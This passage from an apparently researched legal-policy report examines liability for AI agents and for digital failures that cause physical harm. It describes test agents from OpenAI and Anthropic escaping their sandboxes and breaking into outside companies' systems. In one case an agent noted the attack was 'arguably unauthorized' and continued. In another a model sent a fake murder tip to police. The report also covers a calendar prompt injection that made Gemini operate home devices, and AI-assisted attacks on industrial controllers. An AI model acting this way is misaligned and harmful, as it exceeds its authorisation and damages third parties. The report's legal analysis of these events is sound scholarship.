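| Help with proof | Disclosure, and presumptions of defect and causation | Disclosure for high-risk AI systems, and a presumption that the defendant's fault led to the AI's output |

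The withdrawn law would not have given the café a new right. In a country whose courts refuse claims for purely financial loss, the café would still have lost. In France, where the general rule on fault does not exclude such losses, the law would have helped the café sue the surveyors. If the café proved that the firm had ignored the supplier's instructions to review cancelled gas visits, the court could have presumed that this failure led the agent to cancel the engineer, and the firm would have had to prove otherwise. The café would still have had to prove fault. For AI outside the EU's high-risk categories, which probably includes the repairs agent, the presumption applied only if the judge considered causation excessively difficult to prove. Without the law, the café itself has to explain the agent's decision, using whatever evidence French procedure lets it obtain from the firm.

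## What if an AI agent does what would be a crime for a person?

The guest in the flat could win compensation even though nobody had meant any harm. For most serious offences, however, prosecutors must show that the accused knew or intended what was happening, a requirement that lawyers call *mens rea* ("guilty mind"). This keeps people out of prison for accidents, but it also means that an AI agent can do something that would be a crime for a person without anyone behind it committing a crime. Agents from two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, did such things repeatedly in 2026.

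### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do, and had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models got online anyway and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had exchanged messages and files to coordinate it.

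Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public two days later. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board.

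Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and traced the earliest incidents to April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, while another scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into one company's application.

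Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet connection to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the total later rose to four incidents, all in tests that the same company had built.

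In one incident that involved no hacking, a Claude model posed as someone who might know about a killing and filled in a form on a site for giving Philadelphia police tips about unsolved murders. It did this on 18 July, during a test that sent it to randomly selected websites. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had ended up as spam and never reached the centre that vets tips, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

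### A crime without a culprit

Nobody disputes that the agents were OpenAI's, but the incidents lack most of the facts that the civil categories depend on. OpenAI both developed and deployed them, and it had no customer whose instructions or contract might settle who was responsible. No human intended what the agents did. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research only, so OpenAI never sold it as a product.

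Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, the result would read "like a criminal indictment" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The substitution matters because under American law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, and the employee's intent counts as the company's. No equivalent rule covers software. Civil law has a similar gap, since an employer is automatically liable for an employee's carelessness but not for an AI agent's mistake.

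The agents even left the kind of evidence that would help to convict an employee. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion continued. That sentence would be strong evidence of a guilty mind if a person had written it in a diary, but in an agent's log it proves only that the agent produced the warning. No human at OpenAI appears to have read it in time.

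The police tip raises the same problem under a different law. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until late September, so a prosecutor could not prove that any person had the required knowledge.

### What the hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal hacking law in the United States. It applies to almost any computer connected to the internet, and its offences differ mainly in what the accused did after getting in.

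| Provision | Conduct | What prosecutors must prove about the accused's mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Intended the access |
| (a)(3) | Accessing a non-public federal government computer without authorisation | Intended the access |
| (a)(4) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, to further a fraud and gain something of value | Acted knowingly and intended to defraud |
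| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that damage a computer without authorisation | Knowingly sent them and intended the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intended the access; nothing further about the damage |

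The remaining offences concern state secrets, trafficking in passwords and extortion, and they too require knowledge or intent.

The agents' conduct at Hugging Face fits (a)(2) almost perfectly, since they entered servers without permission and took data, but it is hard to find a person who intended that. Fraud under (a)(4) is a poor fit because the agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, which is little evidence that OpenAI had planned a fraud. The malicious package in Anthropic's case looks like a violation of (a)(5)(A), except that no person knowingly sent it. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. That would be difficult in Anthropic's case because its staff thought the models could not reach a real computer.

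A court could in theory avoid the problem by treating the agent itself as the one gaining access. In early August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled this out in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity offers a browser whose agent shops on a user's behalf, and Amazon had told the company to keep it off its site. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that the judges rejected an order against Perplexity and reasoned that a person does the "accessing", never the tool. This reasoning works well enough when a user has asked for a specific product, but it is harder to apply to the Hugging Face case, where the most specific thing any person did was start a test.

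### Can recklessness fill the gap?

Cohen and colleagues think, based on two precedents, that prosecutors have a plausible case under (a)(5)(B), the recklessness provision. OpenAI reduced the safeguards on models it was testing for hacking ability and left them one restricted link to the outside. On this view, the company consciously ignored an obvious risk.

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first programs to spread by itself across the internet. It copied itself much faster than he had expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage, but in 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* because the law required them to prove only that he intended the access. The decision helps a prosecutor of AI companies because Morris was guilty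 even though he did not choose each computer his program entered and was appalled by the result.

The other precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), is a civil case about a software update that Porsche sent remotely to a customer's car. The update allegedly damaged the car's systems, though Porsche had not wanted it to. A federal court in Georgia held that the owner had alleged enough intent for a claim under the Act, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

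In both cases, a human intended the access and misjudged the consequences, so neither shows how the law would treat access that no human intended. Morris wrote a program to enter computers he had no permission to enter, and Porsche chose to send its update to customers' cars. Under (a)(5)(B), prosecutors must prove intentional access without authorisation as well as recklessness about damage, and OpenAI could reply that it never intended its agents to enter Hugging Face.

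OpenAI intended its agents to break into computers as a test, but that intent was not criminal, because attacking a practice target that one owns is lawful. A prosecutor might answer that the agents merely broke into the wrong computers, and that OpenAI's intent transfers to the actual victims, as it does in criminal law when someone shoots at one person and hits another. But the shooter's intent was criminal from the start, and the doctrine only transfers that intent to a different victim.

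Another way to address this problem is *willful blindness*, under which a court treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) applies the idea to companies that give a capable agent a broad goal and deliberately avoid asking how it pursues that goal. The observation in late May is the best evidence for using willful blindness against OpenAI. But by the company's account, the information did not reach the people who needed it, which suggests poor communication more than deliberate avoidance. Some American courts combine what different employees knew to decide what a company knew, but they are much more reluctant to attribute to a company an intention that no single employee had.

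The argument from repetition is more troubling for the companies. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. That is a fair point about blame, but it does not distinguish knowing about a risk from knowledge in the stricter sense, which usually means being practically certain. A company that knows one test in a thousand may end in a break-in knows about a risk, and taking a known risk without good reason is recklessness. Kajunju's argument would therefore succeed against a company that reran the same test in the same set-up after a break-in, but would be weaker against one that had changed its safeguards and been surprised again.

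Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's computer-crime unit for cybersecurity, said he would not consider a charge under the current Act for these hacks. A prosecution would not be much easier under British law, because the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the accused intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. The offence of recklessly impairing a computer also requires that the accused knew the act was unauthorised.

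A White House executive order of 2 June directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But it did not change the definition of any offence, and it is easiest to apply to criminals who instruct an agent to hack. Prosecutors also have discretion, and Techdirt quotes a suggestion from TechCrunch that they might be keener to test the law if a Chinese developer's agents had been responsible, or if the victims had run critical infrastructure.

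No criminal charges had been filed as of 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). California's attorney general opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 30 September. Hugging Face is not an obvious plaintiff, because its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating the break-in and repairing the damage, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). If victims prefer to cooperate with the developer, courts may not rule on these questions for years.

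### Is anyone liable at all?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that current law could leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime for a person. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report for his remark. Ohm was more optimistic at the September hearing. He said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could hold AI companies accountable (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026). He praised the common law for being flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations.

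Ohm and Weil disagree less than these remarks suggest. Ohm accepted that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, and Weil's warning is largely right about criminal liability, though too broad if applied to all liability, because a victim can sue for negligence without proving intent. But Ohm evidently does not think existing law is enough. LaCasse (2026), in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to an AI cyberattack, and a new right for consumers to sue when an AI agent carries out such an attack.

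The hacking law already contains a right to sue, but that right is too narrow to make Ohm's second proposal unnecessary. Under section 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can claim compensation if the case meets certain thresholds, such as a loss of $5,000 within a year. To show a violation, the victim must prove the same intent as a prosecutor, though to a lower standard of proof. Congress also expressly barred claims under this section for the negligent design of software. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company will want to argue that the developer was careless, but it must do so under state law.

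State law has its own limits here. Hugging Face's main losses were probably the costs of investigating and repairing its systems, which a court may class as purely financial. The Philadelphia police lost very little that they could claim for. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's disclosure could not have sued anyone before the company contacted them, because they did not know that anything had happened. A victim's right to compensation may thus depend on a confession by the only party with a reason to stay silent. Ohm told the senators that no law obliged AI companies to report when attackers hacked or exploited their most advanced models. (The White House has since told the companies to report incidents.)

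The FTC does not have to prove intent. It can act against a practice that causes substantial injury to consumers, if they could not reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. Running dangerous tests with inadequate barriers might qualify, but the victims so far have been companies and public bodies, so the agency would have to explain how consumers were hurt. It also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can obtain an order, and the company can be fined for disobeying it. An FTC case could lead to a public investigation and better barriers, but the organisation that was broken into would still have to recover its own losses.

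### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the September hearing, said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product", and argued that the makers should be responsible if they were reckless and the product did serious damage. On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the hacking law to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable, and would let federal and state attorneys general bring cases.

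*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This would be a large change for developers, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the access. OpenAI was measuring its models' abilities, so it could hardly deny knowing about them, and a case on similar facts would depend on whether its barriers had been reasonable.

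This is close to making carelessness a crime. Murphy has said that executives could face prison, which goes further than American criminal law usually does but has some precedent. Under food and drug law, courts have convicted executives who did not know about a violation but had the power to prevent it. The bill would still not make a company criminally liable if it tested its agents carefully and failed, and that seems right. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make developers responsible even when they had taken reasonable care.

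The rule for operators is harder to interpret. Mills describes it as liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. On that reading, an operator need only know that it is running the agent. 葉 instead describes operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage, and requiring them to know about the harm in advance would bring back most of the present difficulty. Both versions also attribute recklessness to the agent, although recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk and courts have only ever looked for it in people. Judges would presumably look for the operator's recklessness instead, but a criminal statute should specify whose recklessness counts.

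Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help much, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. The bill also deals only with hacking, so it would not cover the false murder tip, which a model sent through a form open to everyone. An agent that lied to the police, threatened a witness or forged a signature would raise the same question about intent under other statutes, and Congress would have to amend each of them or adopt a general rule.

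The bill was still a proposal in mid-October. The senators' release, which Targeted News Service carried, used the word "announced". Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced it, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Most of the other Republicans at Hawley's hearing were more worried about falling behind China. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

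## Who oversees digital failures that cause physical harm?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took data, and nobody was hurt. If they had reached a computer that runs pumps or hospital equipment, the same conduct could have flooded a street or injured a patient. Engineers call this equipment *operational technology* (OT) and distinguish it from the *information technology* (IT) that stores files and sends email. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, stressed in testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) that the two differ fundamentally. Staff can usually restart an office server and restore its files, but a burst pipe needs physical repair. Governments nevertheless tend to make one body responsible for digital security and several others responsible for physical safety.

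### How a setting becomes damage

Suppose a city's water utility uses an AI agent to cut its electricity bill. The agent can read tank levels and electricity prices and change pump and valve settings. One afternoon the price of electricity jumps, and the agent decides to stop the flow through a long water main so that the pumps can stop running.

1. The agent sends a command to close the valve to the *supervisory system*, the software through which operators watch and run the plant. The system accepts the command because the agent's account has permission.
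2. The supervisory system passes the command to a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a small, rugged computer wired to the equipment. Many PLCs obey any correctly formed command, since their older communication protocols have no means of checking who sent it.
3. The PLC starts the motor that turns the valve, which closes in four seconds. An experienced operator would have taken several minutes.
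4. The moving water has to stop, and its momentum becomes pressure.

Engineers estimate the surge by multiplying the density of water, the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe, and the change in flow speed. With typical values of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, 1,200 metres per second and 2 metres per second, the result is 2.4 million pascals, or 24 bar, on top of the normal pressure. Many mains are built for 16 bar or less. The full surge develops if the valve closes before the wave travels to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes five seconds in a main three kilometres long.

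No one hacked anything, and every device carried out its commands. A well-designed plant would still have avoided damage, because the PLC might have limited the valve's speed, an *interlock* might have blocked the command while the pumps were running, or a relief valve might have released the pressure. Damage occurs only when such safeguards are missing, disabled or designed for a different fault, which is one reason most software errors in plants hurt nobody.

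An attacker can also try to defeat the safeguards. The computer worm Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme while showing the operators normal readings. A subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee revisited Stuxnet in July 2025.

### Who would deal with the burst main?

In the United States, at least four kinds of body might take an interest.

| Field | Body | Would it deal with the burst main? |
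|---|---|---|
| Information security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | It could offer advice, but has no general power to order a utility to fix its systems |
| Product safety | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Probably not, because an industrial controller is not a consumer product |
| Workplace safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or a state equivalent | Only if workers were hurt or in danger |
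| Drinking water | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies | Yes, if the water became unsafe, but their power over the control software is uncertain |

The information-security specialists may not consider the event their responsibility. Federal law defines a cyber incident as one that endangers a computer system or its information "without lawful authority", and the utility had authorised its agent to move the valve. The European Union's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines incidents more broadly and does not require anyone to have acted unlawfully.

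It can also be hard to tell which kind of event has occurred. In February 2021, an operator at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and reversed it before it did any harm. The county sheriff announced a hack, and the case became a standard warning about water security. Two years later, the former city manager said that an employee had probably made a mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The same change to the same setting would have been a federal crime in one version and a training problem in the other. (Insurers draw a similar line between cyber and property policies.)

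### The inspections that the EPA could not require

The EPA tried to combine the two kinds of oversight. States already inspect drinking-water systems in *sanitary surveys*, which utilities undergo every three years according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). On 3 March 2023 the EPA issued a memorandum interpreting its existing rules to mean that these surveys, or an equivalent process, must also evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology. JD Supra explains that utilities would have had to fix any weaknesses the surveys revealed. The idea was sensible because inspectors already check whether pumps work, and a pump that a stranger can switch off over the internet is unreliable.

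Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the EPA's memorandum in court in April. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, they argued that it was really a new rule, issued without the public notice that the law requires. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it on 11 October, before the court had decided the case. *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023) states that the agency still considered good cybersecurity essential and encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily.

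The water industry also objected. NACWA, which represents wastewater agencies, had joined other associations in arguing that the surveys would be ineffective and would burden utilities and states. The American Water Works Association agreed that strong measures were necessary, but said that sanitary surveys were "not the right tool for the job" (AWWA, 2023). The objection was reasonable, since someone who knows how to inspect a well may know nothing about network security. But the withdrawal left utilities with no substitute inspection.

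The EPA kept a narrower power under a 2018 federal law, which requires drinking-water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their electronic controls, and to certify to the agency that they have done so. The law does not set a minimum security standard, and it exempts the smallest systems, which are often the least able to protect themselves.

Attackers exploited this weakness in 2026. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that they hit at least 30 water systems in 12 states, starting in late July. In Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, they shut down the control system for the treatment plant and well. Officials asked residents to save water until staff restored the system hours later. Some utilities elsewhere told people to boil their water as a precaution, but officials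 reported no major safety problems. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, said the attackers had exploited a lack of basic protections that experts had recommended for decades.

If the 2023 memorandum had stayed in effect, nearly every system on a three-year cycle would have had a cybersecurity review by the time the attacks began. The reviews might not have stopped the attacks, because some would have been superficial, some towns would have delayed repairs, and sanitary surveys do not cover wastewater plants. Still, even an inspector with little training could have asked whether the controls were reachable from the internet.

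The EPA's problem looks more like a gap than an overlap, because the agency tried to act and a court stopped it. On 10 August, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar proposed to close the gap with the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let the EPA assess threats across the sector and require utilities to fix the weaknesses it finds. But some of the resistance has little to do with categories. The country has about 150,000 drinking-water and wastewater providers, most of them small, and Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the relevant committee, argues that they need resources. A small town with a new legal duty and no money would be responsible for the risk only on paper, because it couldn't pay for the fixes.

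### A death in Düsseldorf

On 10 September 2020, ransomware disabled about 30 servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, and the hospital stopped taking emergency patients. The attackers seem to have hit the hospital by accident, since they addressed their ransom note to the university. When police told them that lives were at risk, they handed over the key to unlock the data. By then, an ambulance had taken a 78-year-old woman with a ruptured or failing aorta to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. The longer trip delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died.

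Prosecutors in Cologne opened an investigation into negligent homicide. To convict the attackers of causing the patient's death, prosecutors had to prove that the delay made a difference. After about two months they concluded that they could not prove this, because medical experts judged that she was so ill she would probably have died anyway. The attackers could still face charges of extortion and computer sabotage. In 2023, German authorities issued warrants for three members of the group they held responsible, but believed the three were out of reach.

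The prosecutors' findings don't support the frequent description of this case as the first death from ransomware. The case is also an imperfect example of a missing regulator, because the hospital was large enough to fall under Germany's rules for critical infrastructure, which the federal information-security office enforces. That office had warned months earlier of the weakness that the attackers used. The hospital said it had installed the fix promptly, but the attackers had apparently already got in.

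The failure was mainly in the investigation. The prosecutors asked whether a particular crime had caused a particular death, which is the right question for a criminal trial but a poor way to learn whether an outage harms patients. The hospital turned ambulances away for nearly two weeks. Finding out how this affected patients would have required comparing the outcomes of everyone diverted with those of similar patients in ordinary weeks, which a homicide inquiry into one death does not do.

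Such comparisons can reveal harm that cannot be proved in any individual case. The economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied older American patients who were already in hospital when a ransomware attack began. They found that about 4 in 100 died there, compared with about 3 in 100 in normal times, and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme, from 2016 to 2021. If those figures are right, roughly one in four of the deaths during an attack would not have happened otherwise. Each family would still face the same obstacle as the prosecutors in Cologne, because a one-in-four chance that the attack was to blame is too low to win even a civil case, which is decided on the balance of probabilities.

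A German law that took effect shortly after the attack required every hospital, not only the largest, to protect its IT systems by January 2022. The law makes it clearer who is responsible for preventing an attack, but it does not help a family prove what harm an attack caused.

### Two regulators that widened their category

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a motorway near St Louis. They broke into the car's entertainment system over the mobile network, rewrote the software on a chip connected to the car's internal network, and sent commands that cut the power to the wheels. At low speed they could also disable the brakes.

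Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles under the supervision of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that handles vehicle defects. The company said it had found no defect and was acting out of caution. It had known of a possible weakness in the radios since early 2014 but had not treated it as a safety problem. NHTSA did not need a new law, because the existing one covers any defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, whether the cause is a weak bolt or an open network port, even if nobody has been hurt. In 2016 the agency confirmed in guidance that a cybersecurity weakness could count as a safety defect.

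Some owners sued because they believed they had paid too much for a car that hackers could attack. In 2022, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not produced evidence of that loss. Unlike the regulator, which could act on a danger before it injured anyone, the court required the owners to show that they had already lost something.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a slower route with medical devices. In 2014 it published guidance on building cybersecurity into new devices, and in 2015 it urged hospitals to stop using a model of infusion pump because an intruder could change the dose. Manufacturers did not have to follow the guidance, though the agency could consider security when it judged whether a device was safe. In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the federal law on medical devices, which since March 2023 has required makers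 of new internet-capable devices to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale;
- design and maintain the device so that it is reasonably secure, and supply updates;
- list the software components it contains.

The FDA can refuse to authorise a device whose maker fails to do this. The law applies when a maker seeks authorisation, so it does not cover old equipment that a hospital keeps using unchanged. It also would not have covered the servers in Düsseldorf, which were ordinary IT, not medical devices.

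The EPA made much the same argument as NHTSA, that a digital weakness in equipment is a weakness in the equipment, so boldness does not explain why the car and device regulators succeeded and the EPA did not. NHTSA's statute already defined its job by the danger rather than the cause, and the agency applied it to one company's vehicles after a public demonstration. The EPA announced a general duty for a whole sector in a memorandum, which made it easy to attack on procedure. The FDA avoided that problem because Congress wrote the duty into law.

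The cases also differ in who had to fix the problem. Fiat Chrysler could fix the affected vehicles with a software update, which it mailed to owners on USB sticks, and a device maker can spread the cost of security over everything it sells. A water plant has no single maker, because contractors assemble it from many companies' parts, and a town with a small staff then runs it for decades. Even a well-drafted EPA rule would have depended on state inspectors and thousands of utilities, some of which could not afford to comply.

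### What AI has done near physical controls

In most of the well-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, people used AI to find or prepare a way into a system. Few involved an agent acting alone, and none shows an AI agent damaging a plant on its own initiative.

The most detailed account concerns the water utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into its office network in January 2026 as part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 files recovered by the firm Gambit Security, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line script, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

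The attacker had asked Claude to explore the office network and had shown no interest in the water equipment. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial controls and judged it a valuable target. It noticed that a single password protected the server's login page. It then read the vendor's manuals, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls. Claude's choice of target is the most worrying part, because the attacker apparently had no such aim. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water industry's security-information centre, also stresses that nobody had explicitly told the AI to look for industrial systems.

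Even so, a human started and directed the intrusion. Dragos writes that it has not observed attackers using AI to disrupt plants autonomously, and that current models add speed but no new industrial techniques. The company sells monitoring for industrial networks and would benefit from exaggerating the threat, so its restraint is more credible. If a password had worked and the attacker had wrecked a pump, the victims would have faced an attacker they could not name, a utility that had relied on one password, and AI developers whose products had carried out most of the intrusion. Ohm's proposal for strict liability, as LaCasse describes it, would apply to developers and deployers only for serious physical injury or death, so the utility would still pay for the pump.

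*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August warning from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, concerns a larger number of plants. It describes attackers who use AI to write scripts that resemble legitimate monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies think the attackers are probably exploring systems and preparing for later disruption. They warn that tampering with interlocks or emergency shutdowns could damage equipment and injure staff. They also warn that owners may not realise their controllers are exposed when an outside contractor has remote access. In that situation, the owner and the contractor may each believe the other is managing the risk.

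The clearest case of an AI assistant operating physical equipment is a demonstration from August 2025, in which the researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions to Google's Gemini in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini to summarise the week's appointments, it read the hidden text, and a harmless reply from the user, such as "thanks", then triggered the instructions. In a flat in Tel Aviv, Gemini switched off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler. The researchers had told Google months earlier, and it added protections. Gemini already had permission to control the boiler, so nobody had to break into its controls. The water utility's agent likewise had permission to close the valve.

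Laboratory results suggest that attackers' abilities are growing faster than recorded real-world damage. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes an October study in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%.

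Frenos did not name the models, so its figures are hard to check, and the models planned attacks rather than carrying them out on a working plant. But its researchers used fairly simple software to guide the models, so better tools might raise the scores. Sabin adds that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may stop a plant. An attacker, or an agent that has strayed outside its test environment, could therefore cause damage without understanding what it had reached.

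### Two European laws

The EU addresses software more directly in its physical safety rules than the United States does. Its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, covers factory robots, packaging lines and many other machines. It treats software sold separately to perform a safety function as a *safety component*, whose maker has duties of its own.

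A manufacturer must design a machine so that connecting another device does not create a hazard, and so that its controls withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to make it dangerous. The machine must also record changes to its safety software. If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an independent body must assess it before sale, whereas makers of many other machines can assess their own. The wording leaves it open to argument whether this requirement covers a model that stopped learning before sale.

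The regulation also covers owners who later change a machine, even if they change only its software. Suppose a factory connects an AI agent to a packaging line and lets it raise the speed beyond what the manufacturer planned for, so that the line needs new guards. This may be a *substantial modification*, which makes the factory responsible as if it were the manufacturer.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or network, although medical devices and cars have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the remaining duties apply, they must not put products on the market with known exploitable weaknesses, and they must supply security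 updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Their risk assessments must consider users' health and safety as well as the safety of data.

A maker of connected machinery will have to comply with both laws, which should make it harder to treat a hacked robot as someone else's responsibility. The laws apply less clearly to an agent that a factory rents over the internet, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing that a product needs to perform its functions, but generally not a separate online service. And if such an agent uses valid permissions to choose a bad setting, there may be no exploited weakness to report.

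The Machinery Regulation gives some protection by requiring that errors in a machine's control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. A well-built machine should reject a dangerous setting, whoever sends it. If the setting is within the machine's limits but dangerous for the people working nearby that day, the duty falls on the employer, who under EU workplace law must provide equipment that workers can use safely. The machine's logs may show what happened, but the regulation requires makers to keep them only so that authorities can check compliance. An injured worker would need another legal route to see them.

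## When is medical software a device, and when does it practise medicine?

The maker of an internet-connected infusion pump must show the FDA that intruders cannot easily change the dose. The FDA may have no authority over software that recommends a dose to a doctor, because American law divides responsibility for medicine among several institutions. The FDA regulates *devices*, which include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The states license the people who practise medicine, and their medical boards can suspend a doctor who practises badly. Courts apply *malpractice* law, a form of negligence law, when a patient claims that a clinician gave worse care than a competent colleague would have.

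The FDA oversees the scalpel, while medical boards and the courts judge the surgeon who uses it. Federal law forbids the FDA from interfering with a doctor's choice of a legally marketed device for a patient. A language model is harder to classify because it can do part of the surgeon's thinking, so it could count as a device or as practising medicine.

### The four conditions

*Clinical decision support* is software that helps someone decide on a patient's care. In 2016 Congress removed some of it from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

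1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

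The exclusion requires a licensed person between the software and the patient, so software that gives recommendations directly to patients or their carers remains a device.

In some of the FDA's examples, the classification closely matches the risk. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid review. If the same program predicts a heart attack within 24 hours, it is a device, because a doctor in a hurry cannot check the reasoning. In other examples, the classification depends on the type of data. One blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but sensor readings every half hour count as a pattern, and software that analyses those readings is a device.

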